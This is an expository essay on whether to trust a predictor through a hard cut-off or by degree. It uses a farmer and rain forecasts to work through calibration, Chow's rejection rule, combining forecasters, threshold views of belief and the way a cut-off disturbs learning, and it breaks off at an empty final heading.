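# Trusting a predictor by hard cut-off or by degree

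## Trust, confidence and reliance, and where a cut-off can be placed

People often have to make decisions using predictions whose quality they can only estimate. For example, a farmer hears a forecast every evening of the probability of rain the next day, and must decide whether to cover the hay. The farmer is the learner, the person or system that receives predictions and decides what to do with them. The forecaster is the predictor, which could also be an instrument or a computer program. Even without a forecast, the farmer knows something about the chance of rain, say that it rains on one day in five at this season. The problem is how far the farmer should move from that figure in response to the forecast when the forecaster's reliability is uncertain.

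The simplest rule is a hard cut-off. The learner keeps an estimate of the predictor's reliability, uses the predictions in full once the estimate reaches a fixed threshold, and ignores them below it. Other rules increase the predictions' influence gradually or make it partly random.

### Three quantities and three cut-offs

Stated confidence is the probability the predictor attaches to its own prediction, such as "90% chance of rain". Trust is the learner's estimate of how reliable the predictor is on the kind of question at hand. Reliance is what the learner does with the prediction, which may be to follow it, ignore it, or average it with the learner's own credence (a degree of belief expressed as a probability).

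Trust, confidence and reliance can easily differ, though everyday talk treats them as the same. A forecaster with a dismal record can still claim 95% confidence. A farmer can trust the forecaster's warning of rain and still leave the hay uncovered because there is no time to cover it. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, a review of research on how people use automated machinery, treat trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour. They give a similar example of operators who trust a machine and intend to use it but lack the time to engage it. A person may also have little trust in a system and have to rely on it anyway, as Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*.

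Not everyone would define trust as an estimate of reliability. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, a 2026 preprint on how people choose among AI advisors, follows a common usage in psychology and describes trust as a willingness to accept vulnerability to another party. Castelfranchi and Falcone (2000), in *Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability*, object to any single number, because doubts about someone's competence and doubts about their willingness call for different precautions. The objection has some force even for rain forecasts. If two forecasters are wrong equally often, but one errs at random and the other always overstates the chance of rain, the farmer can correct the second forecaster's errors by lowering the forecasts. A single number hides that difference, although a cut-off still needs one.

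A cut-off can be placed on stated confidence, trust or reliance, and each placement gives a different rule. Suppose the farmer's own credence in rain is 20%, and the farmer covers the hay if that credence is at least 50% after hearing the forecast. Three forecasters differ in stated confidence and in the trust they have earned, on a scale from 0 to 1. With a cut-off on stated confidence, the farmer adopts any forecast of 80% or more and otherwise keeps to 20%. With a cut-off on trust, the farmer adopts any forecast from a forecaster trusted at 0.70 or more. With a cut-off on reliance alone, the farmer averages every forecast with the 20%, using trust as the forecast's weight (a simplification), and applies a cut-off only when deciding whether to cover the hay.

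| Forecast of rain | Trust | Cut-off on stated confidence | Cut-off on trust | Cut-off at the decision only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.60 | 90%: cover | 20%: leave | 62%: cover |
| 55% | 0.80 | 20%: leave | 55%: cover | 48%: leave |
| 75% | 0.65 | 20%: leave | 20%: leave | 56%: cover |

No two columns agree. A cut-off on stated confidence is convenient because it needs no track record, but an overconfident forecaster passes it every day. A cut-off on trust uses the track record, but it adopts a good forecaster's 55% and ignores a middling forecaster's 90%. Because this farmer covers either all of the hay or none of it, the last column still contains a jump, but it comes after trust and confidence have both had their effect.

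Castelfranchi and Falcone likewise argue that the degree of trust is continuous and only the decision to delegate is discrete. That decision also depends on a personal threshold for accepting risk, so two people with equal trust may decide differently. The computer scientist Steve Marsh, who built a model of trust for software agents in the early 1990s, takes a similar view in a chapter of an open textbook, eCampusOntario's *Can We See It?*. He represents trust as a line from −1 (distrust) to +1 and marks a "cooperation threshold" on it. He calls the range between zero and the threshold "untrust", meaning some trust, but not enough for the proposed task.

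Marsh's threshold is not a fixed number. In the next chapter, eCampusOntario's *And so, to Calculations*, he sets it at perceived risk divided by perceived competence, multiplied by the importance of the situation. The learner compares it with situational trust, which is utility times importance times an estimate of general trust. Importance multiplies both sides, so it cancels, and the learner relies when

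utility × general trust ≥ perceived risk ÷ perceived competence.

Suppose utility is 0.8, general trust is 0.75 and competence is 0.8, so the left side is 0.6. If the risk is 0.4, the right side is 0.5 and the learner relies on the predictor. If the risk is 0.6, the right side is 0.75 and the learner does not rely on it, even though trust in the predictor is the same. A hard cut-off at one fixed level of trust would give the same decision in both cases, because it ignores how bad a mistake would be.

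### The trust loop

Trust and reliance affect each other over time. When a prediction arrives, the learner relies on it or not, depending on current trust. After seeing the outcome, the learner revises that trust, and the revised trust determines reliance the next day.

One simple way to revise trust, with T for its current value, is

new T = T + η(s − T),

where s is 1 if the prediction proved right and 0 if it proved wrong, and η (eta) is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the speed of learning. With η = 0.1, a success raises trust from 0.70 to 0.73 and a failure lowers it to 0.63. Older experience fades: after ten further predictions, about 35% of any one day's effect remains. Lee and See report a similar pattern in people, whose trust reacted most strongly just after a fault, with a remainder spread over time. At η = 1 only the last outcome counts. Marsh mentions this extreme in connection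 with tit-for-tat, the strategy in repeated games of copying the other player's last move, where trust in effect goes to its maximum after one good experience and to its minimum after one bad one. Bayesian revision replaces the fixed η with a step whose size depends on how much evidence the learner already has.

The loop works well for the farmer because the next day shows whether the forecast was right, whether or not the farmer used it. Some predictors can be checked only by relying on them. Lee and See contrast a display that marks possible targets, which an operator can check against the raw data without relying on it, with an automatic pump controller, which the operator can observe at work only by letting it run the pump. The pump operator faces selective feedback, which means that the learner sees whether a prediction was right only after relying on it. A distrusted machine then goes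 unused, so it produces little evidence about its reliability, and trust in it is unlikely to grow.

### The step and the logistic weight

Write w for the weight that the learner gives to the prediction, with 1 − w left for the learner's own credence. A hard cut-off on trust at the number θ (theta) is the step function

w = 1 if T ≥ θ, and w = 0 if T < θ.

Graded trust replaces the step with a weight that changes continuously. A common choice is the logistic curve,

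w = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(T − θ))),

which passes through one half at T = θ and rises on either side at a rate set by k. The two rules belong to one family. As k grows, the S-shaped curve steepens, and in the limit it becomes the step everywhere except at θ itself, where the logistic weight stays at one half. With θ = 0.70 the weights are as follows.

| Trust T | k = 10 | k = 100 | k = 1,000 | Step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
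| 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0 |
| 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.27 | 0.00 | 0 |
| 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.73 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 0.90 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 |

The rows for 0.69 and 0.71 matter most, because a learner with a short record can seldom tell those two levels of trust apart. Suppose again that the forecast is 90% and the farmer's own credence in rain is 20%. When trust moves from 0.69 to 0.71, the farmer's final credence rises from 53% to 57% under the gentlest curve, but from 20% to 90% under the step. The slope of the logistic curve never exceeds k/4, so with k = 10 an error of 0.01 in the estimate of trust shifts the weight by at most 0.025, whereas the step has no such limit.

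A smooth curve can still give the wrong weight. With k = 10, a predictor trusted at 0.50 gets a weight of 12%, and nothing in the formula shows whether 12% is right. The learner has to justify θ and k on other grounds, just as the user of a hard cut-off has to justify θ. Instead of averaging, the learner can also use w for randomised reliance, which means following the prediction outright with probability w and ignoring it otherwise.

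### Calibrated forecasts

Trust in a predictor has to be an estimate of something. For probability forecasts, the usual starting point is calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Dawid (1982), in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, explains it with rain. If a forecaster is well calibrated, it rains in the long run on 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain. Suppose the farmer has kept a record of a hundred forecasts.

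| Forecast of rain | Days | Days with rain | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40 | 4 | 10% |
| 30% | 30 | 6 | 20% |
| 70% | 20 | 14 | 70% |
| 90% | 10 | 9 | 90% |

The forecaster is calibrated at 10, 70 and 90%, but its 30% forecasts are too high. Meteorologists plot such records as a curve of observed frequency against forecast probability, with perfect calibration shown by the diagonal. The Met Office's *Reliability and sharpness diagrams* describes these plots for seasonal temperature and rainfall forecasts. A single row gives the farmer only weak evidence, since one more dry day among the ten at 90% would have lowered the observed frequency to 80%.

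Dawid discusses the error in the second row. If "30%" has meant 20% in the past, the user of the forecast might do best to read it as 20%. This response is more discriminating than a hard cut-off, which would have the farmer either accept the forecast as stated or ignore it.

Calibration alone does not make forecasts useful. Rain fell on 33 of the hundred days, so a forecaster who announced 33% every evening would have been perfectly calibrated but would not have helped the farmer decide which days to cover the hay. Dawid makes this point about any forecaster who always quotes the long-run frequency. The mean squared gap between forecast and outcome (counting rain as 1 and no rain as 0) is 0.221 for the constant forecast and 0.138 for the forecaster in the table, even with the miscalibrated row included. A learner who based trust on calibration alone would prefer the constant forecaster,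 despite its larger error.

The learner also cannot rely on the predictor's own claim to be well calibrated. Dawid proves that a coherent forecaster, one whose probabilities obey the laws of probability, must be certain of being well calibrated in the long run if it learns each outcome before making the next forecast. Because this certainty follows from coherence regardless of the forecaster's record, it is no evidence of calibration. Trust must therefore be based on something other than stated confidence, above all on outcomes.

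### Calibrated trust, misuse and disuse

Calibration can also describe the learner's trust in a predictor. Lee and See define trust as calibrated when it corresponds to what the automation can actually do. They call trust that exceeds the automation's capabilities overtrust, and trust that falls short of them distrust. Trust can be calibrated even when the predictor is not. For example, a farmer who knows that a forecaster is hopeless, and trusts the forecaster accordingly, has calibrated trust.

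One of the two further properties Lee and See add is resolution, which is how finely trust distinguishes levels of capability. If forecasters range from barely better than guessing to nearly perfect, but the farmer's trust in them ranges only from 0.68 to 0.74, resolution is poor. A hard cut-off can make reliance similarly coarse even when trust is finely graded. At θ = 0.70, for example, it gives forecasters trusted at 0.71 and 0.99 the same full weight.

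Specificity is the degree to which trust distinguishes between parts of a predictor or between moments. With high functional specificity, a farmer trusts the forecaster on broad winter fronts but not on summer thunderstorms. With low functional specificity, the farmer trusts every forecast equally. With high temporal specificity, the farmer's trust falls on the day the rain radar fails and recovers after its repair. An overall record can hide such differences in reliability. In one of Dawid's examples, the forecasts approach the long-run frequency of an event and are calibrated over the whole sequence, but they are not calibrated over the days that follow an occurrence, because one occurrence makes another more or less likely.

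When people trust automation too much or too little, they may also rely on it too much or too little. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) named these two errors misuse and disuse, and define misuse as overreliance on automation. Disuse is the rejection of automation that would have helped; *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues, 2001) describes it simply as under-use. Lee and See illustrate misuse with the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew did not intervene when the automated navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. Their example of disuse is paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit the controllers could have provided.

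Telling misuse from reasonable reliance is harder than these cases suggest. Raees and Papangelis, who reviewed 22 experiments on people advised by AI systems, report a strict standard under which reliance is appropriate when a person can tell correct advice from incorrect advice and acts on the difference. Someone who accepts every suggestion from an accurate system gets good results but fails this test. Yet a farmer whose only information comes from a forecaster who is right nine times in ten does best to follow every forecast, and will look over-reliant whenever the forecast is wrong. The standard suits learners who can check the advice against their own knowledge. It is fairer to judge the others by how well their policy works over many days. Current measures add to the difficulty. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) notes that researchers have used the number of times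 people follow an AI system's predictions to measure both calibrated trust and appropriate reliance, although the two concepts differ.

Lee and See treat reliance as either on or off because this makes misuse and disuse easier to discuss, but they note that it "is often a more graded process" than engaging or disengaging a machine. The farmer, too, has more than two options in practice, such as covering the best half of the hay or leaving the covers ready at the edge of the field. If reliance has degrees, so do the errors. A learner who gives a forecast a weight of 0.6 when its record warrants 0.5 has over-relied on it, but only slightly.

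## What a cut-off throws away, and when it is the right rule

The best case for a cut-off is a decision with only two options. Suppose the farmer has booked a crew to mow tomorrow, and the evening forecast is rain. The farmer can follow the forecast and cancel the crew, or ignore it and let the crew come. If it rains, cancelling saves a day's wasted wages, a gain of b. If the day stays dry, cancelling wastes good mowing weather, a loss of ℓ. Letting the crew come is the baseline, set at zero.

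Write q for the probability that the forecast is right, given everything the farmer knows. Cancelling then has an expected value of

qb − (1 − q)ℓ,

which is positive exactly when

q > ℓ / (b + ℓ).

With b = 1 and ℓ = 4, the cut-off is 0.8. A farmer who is 79% sure of rain should let the crew come, and one who is 81% sure should cancel.

This jump does little harm because the two options are worth nearly the same around the cut-off. Cancelling loses 0.05 on average at q = 0.79 and gains 0.05 at q = 0.81, so a small error in q loses little. Far from the cut-off, the exact value of q does not affect the choice. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) makes this point with a cut-off of 0.8, where it does not matter whether the probability is above 0.88 or above 0.96. A farmer who faces only this decision can therefore stop estimating q once it is clearly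 on one side of 0.8.

### Chow's rule

Engineers know this result as Chow's rule. Chow (1957) studied machines that read printed characters and can reject a character instead of guessing, and he gave separate weights to errors, rejections and correct readings. *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound* (Hellman and Raviv, 1970) states the rule for two classes. The machine finds the more probable class and rejects the case if that class's probability is below a threshold t, which depends on how bad an error is compared with a rejection.

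*Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) relates the threshold to a ratio of costs, (rejecting − being right) / (being wrong − being right). For the farmer, rejecting the forecast costs 0, being right costs −1 (a gain) and being wrong costs 4, so the ratio is 1/5. That is the highest chance of error the farmer should accept, so the farmer should again follow the forecast only when its chance of being right is above 80%.

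A strict threshold need not reject most cases. Each rejected case would have had a chance of error above 1 − t if answered, and Hellman and Raviv use this to show that the share of cases rejected is at most the error rate without rejection, divided by 1 − t. A machine that errs on 5% of cases when it answers them all will therefore reject at most a quarter of them at t = 0.8.

Chow's rule is still used in selective prediction, where a system withholds some of its predictions. *Selective Time Series Forecasting via Metalearning* (2026) applies it to forecasting and describes the trade-off between coverage, the share of cases with a prediction, and risk, the average loss on those cases. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes that tests for language models state the threshold t in their instructions. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses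 t/(1 − t) points. At t = 0.9 the penalty is 9 points, so a guess raises the expected score only if it is more than 90% likely to be right.

He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, trained a language model on this scoring scheme, with the target written into each prompt. As the target rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the share of questions the model declined to answer rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the rest rose from about 68% to 81%, still well short of the 90% target. The rule guarantees the target only if the probabilities behind it are accurate, and He and colleagues note that a trained model's uncertainty may not match its true chance of being correct.

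An earlier attempt at such training produced nearly the same behaviour at every target. He and colleagues trace the failure to a step that rescaled the rewards within each group of sampled answers. When a group had only two different rewards, the rescaling made the training signal the same whether a mistake carried a large or small penalty.

*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the estimated probabilities are inaccurate, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. A farmer whose forecaster exaggerates the chance of rain could likewise require a higher probability to trust a forecast of rain than to trust a forecast of dry weather. Correcting the exaggeration first would let the farmer keep a single threshold.

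### A cut-off on the action

Chow's rule compares q, the probability that the prediction is right on this occasion, with a threshold set by the costs of a particular action. Neither q nor the threshold is the same as trust in the predictor. Suppose the farmer can respond to a forecast of rain in three ways.

| Response | Gain if it rains | Loss if it stays dry | Cut-off on q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cover the cut hay | 4 | 1 | 0.2 |
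| Postpone spraying the orchard | 2 | 3 | 0.6 |
| Cancel the mowing crew | 1 | 4 | 0.8 |

Suppose also that the chance of rain is 50% before the forecast, and that the forecaster is right on 75% of rainy days and 75% of dry days. After a forecast of rain, q is 75%. The farmer should cover the hay and postpone the spraying, but let the crew come. No fixed cut-off on trust gives all three answers. With a cut-off of 0.75 or lower, the farmer treats rain as certain and cancels the crew. With a higher cut-off, the farmer ignores the forecast, still puts the chance of rain at 50%, and sprays.

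For a given level of trust, q also depends on the learner's prior credence. In a season when it rains on one day in five, the odds of rain before the forecast are 1 to 4. A rain forecast from someone who is right on 85% of rainy days and 85% of dry ones raises them to 17 to 12, so q is only 59%. A farmer with a trust cut-off of 0.8 would accept that forecast and cancel the crew. For q to reach 80% in this season, the forecaster would have to be right 94% of the time.

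A fixed cut-off on trust is therefore right only when the learner has one predictor that gives bare yes-or-no forecasts, the prior and the stakes are the same each time, and the learner has no other use for the forecast. Trust then determines q, so a single cut-off can replace the full calculation.

Deferral to an expert shows how far the fixed rule can go wrong outside those conditions. Soen, Thobaben and colleagues (2026), in *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer*, study classifiers that can pass a case to an expert for a penalty. In their version of Chow's rule, the classifier should defer when the expert's advice is expected to reduce the loss by at least that penalty. Suppose an error adds 1 to the loss and asking the expert adds 0.1. On a hard case, where the classifier errs 40% of the time and the expert 25%, the expert's advice reduces the expected loss by 0.15, which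 is more than the penalty. On an easy case, where the classifier errs 10% of the time and the expert 5%, the reduction is only 0.05. The classifier should therefore defer to an expert who is right 75% of the time but not to one who is right 95% of the time, the reverse of the choices a cut-off on trust would produce.

Decisions with more than two options need more than one cut-off. *Cost-Saving LLM Cascades with Early Abstention* (2025) describes a chain of language models in which each model answers if its confidence is high enough. If its confidence is low, the question goes to the next model, and if it is very low, the chain gives no answer. Both thresholds apply to the same graded confidence score, which the system has to keep until it chooses.

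### Two forecasters who agree

A cut-off on trust does the most damage when the learner has several sources. Suppose two forecasters are each right 75% of the time, on rainy and dry days alike, and make their errors independently. The prior is even, and both forecast rain. Each forecast is three times as likely on a rainy day as on a dry one, so the odds of rain are

1 × 3 × 3 = 9 to 1,

or 90%. The farmer should cancel the mowing crew. A farmer with a trust cut-off of 0.8 ignores both forecasts, because neither forecaster reaches it, and stays at 50%. Five such forecasters in agreement would give odds of 243 to 1, and this farmer would ignore all five.

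If only one forecaster were available, the farmer would be right to ignore it when deciding whether to mow, since 75% is below the 80% needed to justify cancelling. The mistake is to judge the forecasters separately and discard their evidence before combining it. Over a hundred such days, both forecast rain on about 31, and it rains on 28 of those. Cancelling on these days gains 28 days' wages and loses about 12, so a farmer who uses the trust cut-off misses a net gain of roughly 16 days' wages.

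Each forecast adds 1.10 to the log-odds of rain, and the cut-off for cancelling is log 4, or 1.39, so one forecast falls short and two pass it easily. *Odds Law* (2026), a theoretical paper on getting reliable answers to hard problems, first adds up the evidence from checks on an answer as log-odds, then uses Chow's rule to decide whether the total justifies committing to the answer.

The 90% figure holds only if the two forecasters' errors are independent. If the second forecaster only repeated the first, the probability would stay at 75%. Suppose the second copies the first on a random half of the days and makes an independent forecast on the others, and the farmer cannot tell which days those are. When both forecast rain, the odds are then 4.2 to 1, or 81%, barely high enough to justify cancelling the crew. A farmer who suspects more copying than that should let the crew come. Combining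 forecasts therefore requires some knowledge of how their errors are related, which a farmer doesn't need when screening each forecaster separately.

### Outright belief and the lottery

Philosophers have a similar dispute about belief. People have degrees of confidence, called credences, but they also simply believe things, for example that the first train leaves at six. On the threshold view, a person believes a claim outright when their credence in it exceeds some number, such as 0.9. Philosophers often trace this view to John Locke and call it the Lockean thesis.

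*A Normative Comparison of Threshold Views Through Computer Simulations* (Huang, 2022) summarises the best-known objection to a cut-off, Henry Kyburg's lottery paradox. In a lottery with a hundred tickets and one winner, each ticket has a 99% chance of losing, so a person with a threshold of 0.9 believes of every ticket that it will lose. The same person believes that one ticket will win, and these beliefs cannot all be true. Raising the threshold does not help, because the same problem arises in a larger lottery.

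A cut-off on predictions causes the same problem. If a farmer receives ten independent forecasts of a dry day, each 95% likely to be right, all ten pass a cut-off of 0.9. If the farmer then treats them as settled, he will plan on ten dry days, although the chance of getting them is only about 60%. A farmer who keeps the ten probabilities can multiply them to find that chance.

Defenders of outright belief reply that it saves effort. Huang quotes the philosopher Richard Holton, who warns that people who reason with credences risk being "overwhelmed by the huge mass of uncertainty". They have to store a number for every claim and calculate with all of them, whereas someone with outright beliefs can discard the claims they do not believe. Timothy Williamson takes outright belief in a claim to be a willingness to use it as a premise in deciding what to do. Jane Friedman adds that a belief closes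 an inquiry, which even a very high credence does not. Julia Staffel doubts that outright belief saves effort, because moving between beliefs and credences while keeping them coherent takes extra computation.

The effort argument also leaves open where the threshold should be. In one of Huang's examples, a Toronto resident believes the first metro leaves at 6 a.m., but checks the timetable before an early flight. The evidence has not changed, and presumably neither has the credence. Some philosophers conclude that the threshold for belief rises with the stakes. Others hold that the credence falls, which exposes the person to a diachronic Dutch book, a series of bets over time that together guarantee a loss. Chow's rule fits the first view, since the costs change the cut-off but not the probability.

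### Threshold views in timed decisions

Huang tested several threshold views in simulations where patients' chance of dying rises with time. Each simulated doctor has up to 100 time steps to find which of 5 to 15 diseases a group of one to five patients shares. The doctor starts with accurate prior probabilities, receives one test result per step and updates by Bayes' rule. As soon as the doctor believes outright in one disease, the doctor treats it and the run ends. Correct treatment divides the chance of death at that moment by a factor between 1.5 and 2.5, and wrong treatment raises it halfway to certainty. The doctor's score is the expected number of survivors.

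The doctors differ in how many diseases they consider and in how sure they must be before they believe.

| Type of doctor | Diseases considered | Credence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Full list, fixed threshold | All | 0.9 |
| Full list, threshold set by stakes | All | About 0.85 for one patient, 0.95 for five |
| Short list, fixed threshold | The 4 most probable | 0.9 |
| Short list set by stakes | 2 to 6, more when stakes are high | 0.9 |
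| Short list, certainty required | 2 to 6, more when stakes are high | 1 |

Huang ran 3,000 trials for each type of doctor and each number of diseases. The doctors who required certainty did worst at every combination of stakes and difficulty, and in 75% of their trials they reached no belief before time ran out. The other four types had similar scores overall, but each did well in different conditions. With few diseases, the short lists helped little, and the full lists did somewhat better when only one patient was at risk. With many diseases, the short lists were clearly better because they led to quicker decisions, even though they sometimes left out the true disease.

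When doctors who considered every disease raised their threshold with the stakes, the beliefs they reached were more often correct at high stakes. But they so often failed to reach a belief that their accuracy over all trials fell as the number of patients rose. Huang concludes that no simple threshold works well across different problems, and that a rule flexible enough to do so would lose the simplicity that makes thresholds attractive.

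The first conclusion is well supported, but the poor results of the stakes-sensitive threshold are not evidence against a threshold based on the gains and losses from treatment. In these simulations, higher stakes mean more patients, which multiplies the gain from correct treatment (b) and the loss from wrong treatment (ℓ) by the same number. The ratio ℓ/(b + ℓ) does not change, so Chow's rule requires no more certainty for five patients than for one.

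Indecision is also very dangerous in this set-up. With the parameters Huang chose, a patient left untreated for all 100 steps has at least an 86% chance of dying, while the wrong treatment, given when the chance of dying is 20%, raises it only to 60%. An early mistake is therefore better than no decision, which favours doctors who decide quickly. Huang acknowledges that extra caution could help where the penalties for error are heavier.

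### Binary and graded trust in one program

Hunter and Tadey (2023) present T-BEL, a program that can treat trust as binary or graded, in *A System for Updating Trust and Performing Belief Revision*. It stores trust in a source as a trust graph, whose points are possible states of the world. The distance between two points is how strongly the learner trusts the source to tell those states apart. By default, a correct report adds 1 to the relevant distances and a false report subtracts 1.

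In their example, a radio announcer reports on sunshine and humidity. After five correct reports of sunshine, the distance between sunny and dull states is 9, but between sunny-and-dry and sunny-and-humid it is only 2. The announcer now reports that it is sunny and dry. The learner had doubted this, giving that state an implausibility of 2 and every other state 0.

With graded trust, T-BEL adds each state's initial implausibility to its distance from the report, and the learner believes the states with the lowest total.

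| State | Initial implausibility | Distance from report | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunny and dry | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Sunny and humid | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Dull and dry | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Dull and humid | 0 | 9 | 9 |

Two states tie for the lowest total, so the learner now believes that it is sunny but has no view on the humidity. The learner's trust in the announcer about humidity exactly balances its earlier doubt.

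With binary trust, the user chooses a threshold, and the program assumes that the announcer cannot distinguish states whose distance from each other is at or below it. The binary results for this case follow from Hunter and Tadey's definitions. At a threshold of 3, the program assumes that the announcer cannot tell humid from dry, so the learner accepts only the "sunny" part of the report. Because the learner initially considers the humid sunny state more plausible than the dry one, it concludes that the weather is sunny and humid. At a threshold of 1, the learner accepts the whole report and concludes that the weather is sunny and dry. Changing the threshold therefore reverses the learner's firm belief about humidity, although the evidence does not support a firm belief either way.

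The binary method is still useful when strength of belief and strength of trust are not comparable, which is the case Hunter and Tadey offer it for. Adding the two columns makes sense only if a unit of implausibility is worth as much as a unit of trust. Odds make them comparable for the two rain forecasters by putting the prior and both forecasts on one scale. A learner who can only rank beliefs and sources, not assign them probabilities, may have no common scale.

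A program can also keep graded trust and apply a cut-off only when choosing whom to believe. *Reasoning about Simultaneous Change in Trust and Belief* (Hunter, 2024) gives each source a whole number, lower for greater trust, and counts a source as trusted at 0 or below. In the main example, an investigator at a crime scene trusts Juan at −1 and distrusts Alma at +1. Alma reports that someone forced the door and that the house contains a crowbar, and Juan then denies both. When the investigator finds a crowbar, Juan's number rises by 2 and Alma's falls by 2. The investigator now trusts Alma instead of Juan, and so also accepts that someone forced the door.

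If Juan had started at −3, he would still be trusted after his mistake, at −1. The graded record preserves a reputation that the label "trusted" would have hidden. But Alma is now at −1 as well, and their reports about the door conflict. The program takes in trusted sources' reports in the order they arrived, and later reports override earlier ones, so the investigator sides with Juan and believes that nobody forced the door. If Alma had spoken second, the investigator would have believed her instead.

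## How a hard cut-off disturbs learning

The examples so far showed a learner's trust on a single day. A learner who receives forecasts for years keeps revising that trust, and under a hard cut-off, a small revision can switch the learner from ignoring the predictor to relying on it completely, or the reverse.

Suppose the farmer counts the forecaster's hits and misses, starts both counts at one, and estimates the forecaster's accuracy as

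hits / (hits + misses).

The initial hit and miss keep the estimate from jumping to 0 or 1 after the first forecast. In Bayesian terms, the estimate is the mean of a Beta distribution. The farmer applies a hard cut-off of 0.8 to this estimate.

### Flipping

After 16 hits and 3 misses, the estimate is 17/21, or 0.81, and the farmer follows the forecasts. One more miss lowers it to 17/22, or 0.77, and the farmer gives the forecasts no weight. If the next three forecasts are right, the farmer ignores all three before the estimate returns to 20/25, or 0.80, and the farmer starts following the forecasts again.

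The miss that caused this was weak evidence, because with so short a record the standard error of the estimate is about 0.08, twice the drop. A logistic weight centred on 0.8 with k = 10 would have fallen only from 0.52 to 0.43.

A running score makes the pattern easier to follow. The estimate is at least 0.8 exactly when there are at least four hits for every miss, so let

score = hits − 4 × misses.

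A hit adds 1 to the score, a miss subtracts 4, and the farmer follows the forecasts while the score is zero or more. If the forecaster is right 80% of the time, the score stays level on average and keeps crossing zero however long the record grows, so the farmer keeps starting and stopping following the forecasts. If the forecaster is right 90% of the time, the score rises by half a point a day on average, and the farmer eventually follows the forecasts for good.

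With this way of counting, flipping mainly affects predictors whose accuracy is close to the cut-off. If the learner faces a single decision and has set the cut-off by Chow's rule, it does about as well following such a predictor as ignoring it, so flipping does little harm. Flipping does more harm when switching has drawbacks of its own, or when the learner uses the same forecasts for other decisions.

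If the farmer's memory fades, the farmer will keep dropping and taking back even a good forecaster. Under the rule new T = T + η(s − T) with η = 0.1, two misses in a row take trust from 0.90 to 0.73, and it takes three hits in a row to bring it back above the 0.8 cut-off. A forecaster who is right 90% of the time misses twice in a row about once every hundred days.

Using two cut-offs, as thermostats do, reduces the switching. The farmer might stop relying on the forecaster when the trust estimate falls below 0.7 and resume only when it reaches 0.8. But between 0.7 and 0.8, reliance depends on which cut-off the estimate crossed last, so two farmers with the same estimate may treat the same forecast in opposite ways. Two cut-offs also address only the switching caused by chance. When forecasts change the outcomes they predict, reliance can oscillate even when chance plays no part.

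### Lock-out

The farmer can recover from a mistaken rejection because feedback continues afterward. The pump operator gets feedback only when the automatic controller runs, so once the operator's estimate falls below the cut-off, the controller stays off and the estimate never changes again.

Suppose the operator's counts stand at 8 hits and 2 misses, so the estimate is exactly 0.8 and the score is 0. The controller's true accuracy is p, which is above 0.8, so the operator ought to keep it. To find the chance that the operator drops it anyway, let u(s) be the probability that the operator never drops a controller whose score is s. The next run takes the score to s + 1 with probability p and to s − 4 with probability 1 − p, so

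u(s) = p·u(s + 1) + (1 − p)·u(s − 4),

where u is 0 for any negative score. Now add up these equations for every score from 0 to some large number n. Most of the terms cancel, leaving

p·u(0) = p·u(n + 1) − (1 − p)·[u(n − 3) + u(n − 2) + u(n − 1) + u(n)].

Because p is above 0.8, the score rises on average, and the operator will almost never drop a controller whose score is already very high. As n grows, every u on the right therefore approaches 1, which gives p·u(0) = p − 4(1 − p). The probability that the operator drops the controller is 1 − u(0), or

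4(1 − p) / p.

| True accuracy of the controller | Chance that the operator drops it |
|---|---|
| 0.85 | 71% |
| 0.90 | 44% |
| 0.95 | 21% |
| 0.99 | 4% |

Most of this risk comes in the first four runs, when any miss takes the score below zero. A controller that is right 90% of the time has a 34% chance of missing at least once in those runs. A longer record with the same estimate does not reduce the risk. A record of 80 hits and 20 misses also gives a score of 0, so the operator still drops a controller with 90% accuracy 44% of the time. If the record starts above the cut-off, at 12 hits and 2 misses for example, the chance falls to 15%.

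Operators who keep a poor controller see it fail and eventually drop it, but they see nothing more of a good controller once they drop it, so the lasting errors are all good controllers wrongly dropped. If a plant had a hundred controllers, each right 90% of the time, its operators would discard about 44 of them, and the good records of the other 56 would seem to confirm that the rule worked. In *Learning to Trust Experience*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026) argue that a learning program faces the same danger, because filtering out distrusted experience risks losing information irreversibly after early misjudgements. They recommend weights that the program can later revise.

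### No slope to follow

Many learning programs improve by calculating how their error would change if a setting moved slightly, then moving the setting a little in the direction that reduces the error. This rate of change is called the gradient. A hard cut-off gives such a program no usable gradient, because a step function is flat on both sides of the cut-off and has no defined slope at the cut-off itself.

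Suppose trust in the forecaster is 0.77 and the cut-off is 0.80. The forecast is 90%, the farmer's own credence is 20%, and it rains. The farmer ignored the forecast, so the squared error is 0.64. Lowering the cut-off to 0.79 leaves the error at 0.64, so a program that tests small changes detects no improvement, although a cut-off of 0.77 would have reduced the error to 0.01. With a logistic weight and k = 10, lowering θ from 0.80 to 0.79 reduces the error from 0.252 to 0.235, so the program can keep lowering it.

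A very steep logistic curve has almost the same defect as the step. With k = 1,000, the slope at this point is less than a billionth, too small to guide any practical adjustment. The curve has to be gentle over the range of the learner's trust estimates.

A learner can still choose a cut-off by trial. The farmer could apply cut-offs of 0.70, 0.75 and 0.80 to last year's forecasts and keep the one with the smallest total error. This works for one number, but a program that calculates trust from thousands of adjustable settings would have far too many combinations to try. Another option is randomised reliance, in which the learner follows the forecast with probability w. The average error is then w times the error from following the forecast plus 1 − w times the error from ignoring it, which changes smoothly with w.

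### Following the leader

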